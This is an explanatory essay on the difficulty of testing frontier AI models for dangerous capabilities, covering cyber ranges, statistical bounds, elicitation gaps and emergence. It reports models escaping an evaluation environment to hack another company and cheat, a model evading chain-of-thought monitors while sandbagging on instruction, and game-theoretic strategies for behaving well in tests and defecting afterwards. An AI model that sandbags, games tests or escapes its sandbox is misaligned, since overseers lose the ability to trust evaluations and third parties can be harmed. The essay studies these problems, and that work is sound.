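# Why testing frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities is hard

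## What a dangerous-capability test is meant to show

A dangerous-capability test is meant to show whether an AI model can do something that could cause or enable severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests while they build a model and before they release it, and outside organisations run some of their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, who may use it and what protections it needs.

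Testers concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, though the boundary is loose. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, said it chose systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general abilities, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems.

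Most testing focuses on four dangers. In cybersecurity, testers want to know whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, or carry out an intrusion from first access to data theft. In biology and chemistry, they test whether it can get someone past the practical obstacles to making a weapon. Autonomous AI research is a concern because a model that did much of a developer's research could produce stronger models faster than anyone could prepare for them. Loss of control covers models that act against the people running them, including by scheming, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as covertly subverting the developer in pursuit of unintended goals.

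An impressive capability is not necessarily dangerous. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model that can explain uranium enrichment, for example, does not supply the centrifuges needed to do it.

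Developers do most of the testing, since they have the model first and know the most about it. METR, an American nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research specialises in testing models for scheming. AISI tests models for the British government, focusing mainly on cyberattack, chemical and biological misuse, autonomy and the strength of safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests models for national security risks. Developers also bring in specialist firms and nonprofits to run tests in single domains.

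### From a score to a decision

Several large developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability the developers would consider intolerable without stronger safeguards. When a model reaches a threshold, the framework requires the developer to add protections or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

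How much testing is needed depends on the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a rough progression. The simplest method is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, testers may not need to go further. Otherwise, they look for a bottleneck, a skill that experts believe would-be attackers need but lack, and check whether the model provides it. If no bottleneck remains, they can simulate a large part of the attack, for instance by giving novices a harmless version of the laboratory work and comparing those who have the model with those who do not.

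OpenAI's biology tests are bottleneck tests. Its "High" threshold concerns meaningfully helping novices create known severe threats, which nobody can safely measure directly. OpenAI hypothesizes that laboratory skill is a main obstacle, so it uses four sets of questions about laboratory work as stand-ins. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with that model in September, describes one set of 322 virology problems. A model gets credit for a problem only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the passing mark at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%. The model passed three of the four sets after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

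The 31% is therefore an indicator, not the threshold itself, which is about novices and weapons. The indicator's value depends on whether OpenAI is right about the obstacle.

### One test from start to finish

Cybersecurity allows more direct tests, because testers can build a whole network, called a cyber range, and let a model attack it. AISI's "The Last Ones" is a well-documented example.

In the threat scenario, an attacker already has a foothold in a small, poorly defended company network and wants the data in a protected internal database. AISI turned this into a 32-step task in which the attacker explores the network, steals passwords, moves between machines and takes the data. AISI says the test network has four subnetworks and about 20 machines, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the task.

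A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard scaffold for this range. The model reasons in writing, issues a command, reads the result and repeats the process. It can use the tools in Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. When the record of earlier work grows too long, the scaffold condenses it. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

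Testers repeat each task because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports ten attempts by that Anthropic model at a 32-step attack. The model completed an average of 22 steps and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did three times. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

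The last stage is to compare the result with the exact wording of a threshold. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened (well-secured) critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Even a model that solved The Last Ones every time would not have shown either ability, because the network in that test is weakly defended. AISI drew a correspondingly narrow conclusion, that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, vulnerable networks to which it already had access.

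AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 such runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. For these tests, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

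OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra that rating in September, based on other evidence. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model spent 29 hours developing a working attack on a web browser. Experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. But Irregular, an outside security company, also tested the model and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The rating was therefore a judgement based on mixed results, which another reader might have weighed differently.

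OpenAI began acting on this judgement before it was final. In August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited a recent security incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach Critical as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. By the time it released Astra, it had encrypted the saved copies of the model, isolated them more tightly, extended monitoring and introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it.

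### What a model can do and what it tends to do

AISI told Mythos Preview to attack the network, so the result is evidence of capability (what the model can do) but hardly any evidence of propensity (what it tends to do unasked). Terminology varies, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety eval" only for tests of propensity, which check whether the model did the right thing with a given input.

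A model with no bad tendencies can still be dangerous if it obediently helps a criminal, as CSIS points out, and a badly behaved model may be too weak to do much damage. For misuse, it makes sense to measure capability first. A model's habit of refusing harmful requests is limited reassurance if users can persuade it to comply, or if a thief who copies the model can train the habit away. Testers therefore often switch safeguards off, or use a "helpful-only" version of the model that rarely refuses. Loss of control, by contrast, requires a model that is both able and inclined to act against its developer.

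### Why a test gives a lower bound

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs an upper bound on what a skilled and patient user could get the model to do, and that bound must fall below the threshold. But a test measures only what the model did with one scaffold, one budget and one set of prompts.

A dangerous-capability test records a score, *s*, which the tester compares with a threshold, *T*. The best score anyone could realistically get from the same model is *c*. If the test is sound, *s* ≤ *c*. Elicitation is the work of raising *s* towards *c*, and the difference *c* − *s* is the elicitation gap. If *s* is at or above *T*, *c* must be too, so the model has reached the threshold. If *s* is below *T*, the tester can't conclude that *c* is also below *T* without grounds for thinking the gap is small. The next section covers the theoretical question of what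 could count as such grounds.

A test can miss a capability by chance. Suppose Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones was the three in ten that AISI observed. A tester who ran one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing no complete attack. With five independent attempts, the chance would still have been 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Refusals can also make a test understate what a model can do. On a set of 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, well below OpenAI's mark of 80%. But the model had declined to answer many of them, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI calls such adjusted scores a conservative upper bound. They allow for the largest effect refusals could have had, but not for what better prompting or further training might add, and OpenAI describes its evaluations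 as a lower bound on what the model could do.

### Four ways to miss a capability

A false negative is a result that reports no dangerous capability where there is one. Weak elicitation can cause one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that when the consultancy tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, until a cheap harness (another word for a scaffold) closed the gap. Anyone who saw only the first ranking would have attributed the difference to the models, when much of it came from the software around them. To improve elicitation, AISI works on prompts, settings, scaffolds and further training, but in 2024 it thought it was still far from the most that a motivated user could get out of a model.

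Better elicitation does not help when nobody has written a test for the behaviour. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The evaluation was supposed to measure hacking skill inside the environment. AISI also found something unexpected that summer, during 122 runs it had set up to compare two cyber ranges.

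A model might also behave better in a test than elsewhere if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Or it might sandbag, which means deliberately underperform. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform without being caught, the model was able to evade the monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. This is evidence that the model could hide an ability, but not that it does so unprompted.

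Finally, the tester may have too little time or information. AISI's 2024 plan allowed a few days for automated tests, one or two weeks for a standard examination, and several weeks for the deepest kind, with expert attackers and studies of human volunteers. Developers have often given testers access for only a short time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model before release, and argues that no test of that version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These causes also make one another worse, because a tester in a hurry will usually do a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities.

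### Tests can also overstate

The inequality *s* ≤ *c* fails when a test is unsound. GPT-6 Astra got full marks on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, but OpenAI suspects that prior exposure to old flaws inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different published one from memory. OpenAI therefore added a version with only flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did far better on it than its predecessor. Scores can also be too high if testers tune their scaffold on tasks they later use for measurement, so AISI keeps the two sets separate.

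A sound score can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking what an experiment measured and which claims that supports. In one biology study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multi-stage procedure. Taken alone, the first result would have suggested much more practical help than the second trial found. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot rule out a larger effect from the much stronger models released since.

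## Theory: what a test that finds nothing can prove

When a model fails every run of a test, the tester can use probability theory to calculate the exact chance that this was bad luck. Ruling out the other causes of a false negative requires further assumptions, and most theoretical work on testing is about which assumptions would be enough.

### Runs without a success

Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

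*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound. For large *n* it is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that this many runs would show a 1-in-10,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

If Claude Mythos Preview had failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones, AISI could have ruled out only success rates above 26%. Much lower rates would still matter to an attacker, who can usually try again. At a success rate of 5%, five test runs would all fail 77% of the time, while an attacker with 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers can't easily do enough runs to detect such low rates when each run uses up to 100 million tokens.

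Short questions are easier to repeat, but testers often use them to look for rarer behaviours. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a thousand test runs, though a million uses would produce about 100 cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight sets of harmful prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, there is a 73.1% chance that a set of 313 prompts will produce no harmful answers. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets has 2,100.

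### What independence requires

The formula assumes that each run is an independent sample of the conditions the tester cares about. Suppose a tester gives a model ten tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and the model fails all 300 attempts. If success depends mostly on the task, repeated attempts at the same task add little information. The evidence is then closer to that from ten runs than from 300, and the upper bound is nearer 26% than 1%.

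Several developers' published figures have this problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can go straight into the formula, and a "0%" reported without the number of trials supports no bound. The audit looked at only one document per developer, so it can't establish how common the problem is.

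The wording of a request can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When they took a single answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. They also had another model paraphrase the requests, with no attempt to trick the models being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in ten million to 28% under the worst of 25 paraphrases. A tester could have repeated the original wording thousands of times and learnt almost nothing about how the model would respond to that paraphrase.

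The conditions of use may also differ from those of the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with little snow and then sold in a snowy region. Suppose some trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in one real input in ten, and always causes harm. A tester who runs 1,000 tests will probably not see the trigger. Srivastava's lower bound implies that no method of analysing the results can guarantee an average error below about two percentage points in the estimated rate of harm. Srivastava also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some triggers are practically impossible to find from outside the model, even for a tester who chooses inputs cleverly.

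### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A tester can learn more from a small sample by measuring near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each query's elicitation probability, its chance of producing an unwanted output, even for queries that produced none in the test. This probability is tiny for most queries and much larger for a few. As users send more queries, the highest probability among them is likely to rise.

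Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found that this growth is regular enough to extrapolate. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the score exceeded by one query in *n* should rise in a straight line with log *n*. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment, which lets them estimate either the worst query's probability or the chance that at least one of many queries produces the output.

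To check the method, they generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used small subsets to predict larger ones. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. When they forecast the worst query across all their settings, 72% came that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts understated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

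These are good results for such small samples, but the conditions were favourable. Test and deployment queries came from the same source, and the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Real models receive billions of queries, some from attackers who adapt. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling full answers takes much more computation.

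Later work has reduced the number of samples needed. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered version, and then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no such answer 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's answers. They estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into stages, each more extreme than the last. If one in ten of the prompts that reach each of four stages passes it, one in 10,000 passes all four. So far they have used this for excessively long and repetitive answers,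 and their probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts, not to real use.

OpenAI has compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with the rates seen after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. For that model, the forecasts were also no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would not change, although they did better on most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

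This kind of forecast concerns propensity among ordinary users and has little bearing on what a skilled attacker could achieve. Even for propensity, the sampling limit still applies. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

A person might use prompts, tools and further training to get a model to do something dangerous. An input in deployment might also unlock dangerous behaviour that never appeared in testing. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, treats these as separate problems that need separate upper bounds. It calls the work of establishing the first bound "human-bounding" elicitation and the second "generalization-bounding" elicitation.

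To set an upper bound on what people could do with a model, a developer hires a red team, a group that plays the attackers. The bound holds if the red team is at least as capable as the attackers it represents. Redwood thinks this is fairly simple to judge, since it only requires comparing the two groups' labour and skill. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists.

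The argument also assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed, but people keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods. A developer that keeps its model secure can repeat the test as methods improve and respond if the model becomes too dangerous. If it publishes the weights, it loses that option, and no red team can try everything that people who later work on the model might try.

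It is harder to put an upper limit on the capabilities that inputs in deployment might unlock, because this means comparing the model in the test with the same model elsewhere. One approach is to prompt a helpful-only version of the model. The developer must list the reasons the model might underperform, such as sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks or a habit of imitating less capable humans, and then argue that helpful-only training removed most of these and that the rest are unlikely.

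The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This works only if any underperformance in the test also occurs during training, training penalises it, and the penalty removes it. Each assumption can fail. Redwood imagines a developer that has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five of them. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and collusion is among the five held back for the test, training never penalises the sandbagging. Human graders may also fail to recognise underperformance if the model's best strategy is one that no human would think of.

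Researchers can check some of these assumptions by deliberately hiding a capability in a model and trying to recover it. As a shortcut, Redwood also suggested arguing that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting alone would be enough. That argument was reasonable when Redwood made it, but it is much less so now that GPT-6 Astra has evaded monitors while following instructions to underperform.

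### Gaps between tests

Testing leaves gaps even when the models are honest and the testers are skilled, because each test covers a limited range of difficulty and models keep improving. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how such gaps delay the discovery that an AI system has crossed a threshold.

They put all dangers on a single scale, *y*, and give the tests a sensitivity *r*(*y*) at each point on it. The tester's estimate is the highest level of danger that any test detects. If the threshold is *T* and the model's true level is *c*, the chance of missing the crossing is

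exp(−∫ *r*(*y*) d*y*), with the integral running from *T* to *c*.

The chance of a miss depends on the tests' total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's true level. Tests below the threshold don't reduce that chance, however sensitive they are.

In the worked examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and models advance by one unit per time step. The strong set of tests has a sensitivity of 2 per unit, and the weak set has 0.5. If sensitivity is the same all along the scale, the strong set detects the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, while the weak set takes 1.5 and has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing entirely.

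Now suppose the tester runs out of resources and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. For the weak set, the total sensitivity beyond the threshold is 0.5 + (4 × 0.1) = 0.9, and exp(−0.9) gives a 41% chance of never noticing the crossing. The strong set's chance is only about 9%, because it is likely to catch the crossing between levels 5 and 6. The weak set's average delay falls to 1.27 steps, but that average covers only the crossings it detects. If the threshold lies beyond the point where sensitivity drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

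Bova and colleagues conclude that a tester with a fixed budget should divide it between tests just ahead of current models and tests for more severe dangers. A tester who spends nearly all of it on severe dangers may get no warning before a model reaches the threshold. If the whole budget goes on current models, the next model may be more capable than the tests can measure.

The numbers are only illustrations. Real dangers don't lie on one scale, and the model leaves out false positives. Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they found it hard to infer sensitivities from evaluations published by Apollo Research and METR. The more robust lesson is that developers need tests well above a threshold before they can be much reassured by a test near it that finds nothing.

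### A model that responds to being tested

The calculations above treat the model's behaviour as fixed. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to analyse what happens when a model chooses its behaviour with the test in mind. In its example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never deliberately writes insecure code, which the paper calls defecting. Customers then use it 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is misaligned and would prefer to defect.

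If a misaligned model always defected on 1% of tasks, a clean record would be excellent evidence of alignment, because only about one such model in 23,000 would pass. But a misaligned model that can distinguish tests from real use will behave well in every test and defect afterwards. Aligned and misaligned models then have identical records, so the company should still put the chance of misalignment at 50%.

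In the intermediate case, the model can't tell tests from real use, so it must choose one defection rate, *p*, for both. If its only goal is successful defections, it maximises (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*, the chance of passing multiplied by the number of later defections. The best choice is *p* = 1/1,001. The model then has a 37% chance of passing and, if it does, defects about ten times in 10,000 uses. A clean record should lower the company's estimate of misalignment from 50% to about 27%.

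More tests would not improve the odds of catching this model, because it would defect less often to compensate. With 10,000 tests it would still pass 37% of the time, but would then defect only about once. If the model values being released and behaving well more than about a thousandth as much as a defection, its best choice is never to defect.

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) provides the formal theory behind this. "Imperfect recall" means that the model can't tell whether it has already passed the tests and is now in real use. With enough tests, the tester can then either screen out a misaligned model or discipline its behaviour as much as they like. If the tester can't commit in advance to a testing policy, testing helps only when the model has imperfect recall.

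Real models will often have partial clues about whether they are being tested. Chen and colleagues find that screening can still work despite these clues, but Kovařík and colleagues describe a case where testing becomes useless. If real use often contains a clue that could never appear in a test, a misaligned model can pass any number of tests by behaving well until it sees that clue. If the clues appear mostly in tests instead, the model may take their absence as a sign of real use and misbehave, so a sufficiently realistic test can catch it.

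Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking these results too literally. For instance, their simplest theoretical models assume that the tester recognises every defection, but a capable AI model might write a flaw that looks like an honest mistake. In tests for dangerous capabilities, the strategic incentive is to sandbag, so failing a task is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability, though succeeding is still just as strong evidence that it has it. Later sections cover how often current models recognise tests.

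### Whether a test can rule danger out

This asymmetry is central to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Barnett and Thiergart worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has brought out everything the model can do.

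The main example is a set of software flaws called buffer overflows, from the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of them. With a better scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when given several.

A test that finds nothing cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, because no finite set of failures rules out a prompt or scaffold that nobody has tried. Barnett and Thiergart add that a dangerous ability may emerge without the milder "precursor" abilities that developers rely on for warning. Fine-tuning can't fully solve the problem, because testers have no examples for teaching a model a skill that no human has.

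The claim is weaker for misuse. Barnett and Thiergart concede that testers then need to bound only what people could get from the model, so the evidence can be good enough if testers are better at elicitation than attackers. Redwood's human-bounding argument is similar. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that testers in 2024 met this condition, especially against states or when attackers can obtain the weights, but better testing could change that. Their case is stronger for a misaligned model, which might use abilities that no human had found.

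Many decisions also don't require proof. A developer needs to know how likely its tests would have been to miss the ability if the model had it. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the ability, and its tests never give false positives. If the tests would miss the ability 10% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If they would miss it 60% of the time, the chance falls only to 13%. A clean result is evidence in both cases, but a developer might reasonably release the model in the first case and keep testing in the second.

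A safety margin turns this into a rule. The developer estimates how much the score *s* might rise with better elicitation, takes a high but plausible value *m*, and requires *s* + *m* to be below the threshold *T*. If *T* is 70 and *m* is 20, a score of 40 passes, while a score of 60 leads to stronger safeguards or more testing. Redwood Research similarly says that elicitation need not remove all underperformance if the margin covers what remains. OpenAI's adjustment for refusals is a limited version of such a margin.

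This reply works for many ordinary decisions, provided that the developer can estimate *m*. The Naptime result shows how large *m* can be, since a starting score of 5% would have needed a margin of 95 points. A developer can learn from how much elicitation improved the scores of earlier models, but a new technique may add more than any previous one did. The tolerable chance of error also depends on the harm. A 1% upper bound on the rate of a minor fault may be acceptable, but it would allow up to 10,000 cases in a million uses. For a model that may be sandbagging, past improvements are a poor guide to *m* because they come mostly from models that were not sandbagging.

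## Scaling studies: whether capabilities appear suddenly or gradually

A safety margin accounts for the possibility that better elicitation will reveal more capability in an existing model, but developers also have to decide how soon to test the next one. Current models' scores give some warning if capabilities grow gradually, but if capabilities appear suddenly, a model that fails a test completely may be followed by one that passes. Researchers have argued since 2022 about which pattern holds, mostly by comparing models of different sizes.

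In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, falls smoothly and predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Researchers call these relationships scaling laws. But a tester wants to know whether a model can do a particular task, which the loss does not directly measure.

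### Abilities missing from small models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of examples.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) plots scores against training compute, the number of operations used to train each model. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

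It is easy to misjudge why a model fails a test. The largest GPT-3 model performed at chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the model's design might be to blame and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later beat chance without that change. Anyone who had accepted the developers' explanation would have expected larger models of the same design to keep failing.

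Some elicitation techniques also started working only above a certain scale. Prompting a model to reason in writing gave no advantage over ordinary prompting until models were trained with about 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but improved much larger ones. Testers therefore can't rule out a technique for a new model just because it failed on the previous one.

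However, the size at which an ability appears varies between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. They suspected that PaLM had better training data and a better design.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose the loss on each token falls smoothly with the number of parameters *N*, following (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

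*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α)

If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of getting a whole *k*-token answer right is *p*ᵏ, and the average number of wrong tokens is *k*(1 − *p*). For a five-token answer, raising *p* from 50% to 90% raises the chance of a perfect answer from 3% to 59% and lowers the average number of wrong tokens from 2.5 to 0.5. A graph of perfect answers against model size will therefore look like a jump, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily.

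Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether capabilities appear suddenly or gradually in four GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability to do four-digit addition seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size.

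"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also tested the models on many more questions. Small models that had seemed incapable did slightly better than chance, even when only perfect answers counted. The original tests had too few questions to catch their rare correct answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks. More than 92% of the hand-labelled emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, they replaced the second rule with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps in performance disappeared.

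Finding a smooth curve after large models have been built is easier than using one to predict what they will do. Before Schaeffer's work, Wei and colleagues had found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the ordinary scores stayed near chance, but this did not let them predict when those scores would rise. Schaeffer went further than the evidence when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists thought his work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

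### Jumps that survive a smoother score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found jumps in performance that persisted when they changed the scoring metric. They tested models at different points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. They measured accuracy, the probability each model assigned to the correct option, and the Brier score. All three began to improve markedly only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

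"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" proposed defining emergence by pre-training loss instead of model size. This would explain why a small, well-trained model can have an ability that a larger one lacks. It might also help testers, since a developer could watch the loss and test more often as it approached the level at which a capability appears. But the developer would need to know that level in advance, and for a new dangerous capability there is no earlier model to learn it from.

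At least one artificial task has a stronger kind of threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring rule cannot make a model with fewer layers solve it. The result matters less for most practical tasks, because a model can often make up for having too few layers by writing out intermediate steps.

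*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that scoring can create false jumps, but reports abrupt changes in small models even under continuous measures. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a text from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

Researchers disagree partly about what should count as emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability is still emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail score but improves gradually under a finer one. For a tester, that depends on which score corresponds to the harm.

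### When harm requires every step

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues did not argue that all-or-nothing scores are illegitimate. These scores are right for some dangers, such as data theft, because a model that gets through most of a network but never reaches the protected data has not stolen it.

Suppose a task has 32 steps, as The Last Ones does. If every step must succeed, and each succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of completing the task is *p*³².

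| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed before the first failure | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Chance that ten runs include no completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 99% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 71% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | under 0.001% |

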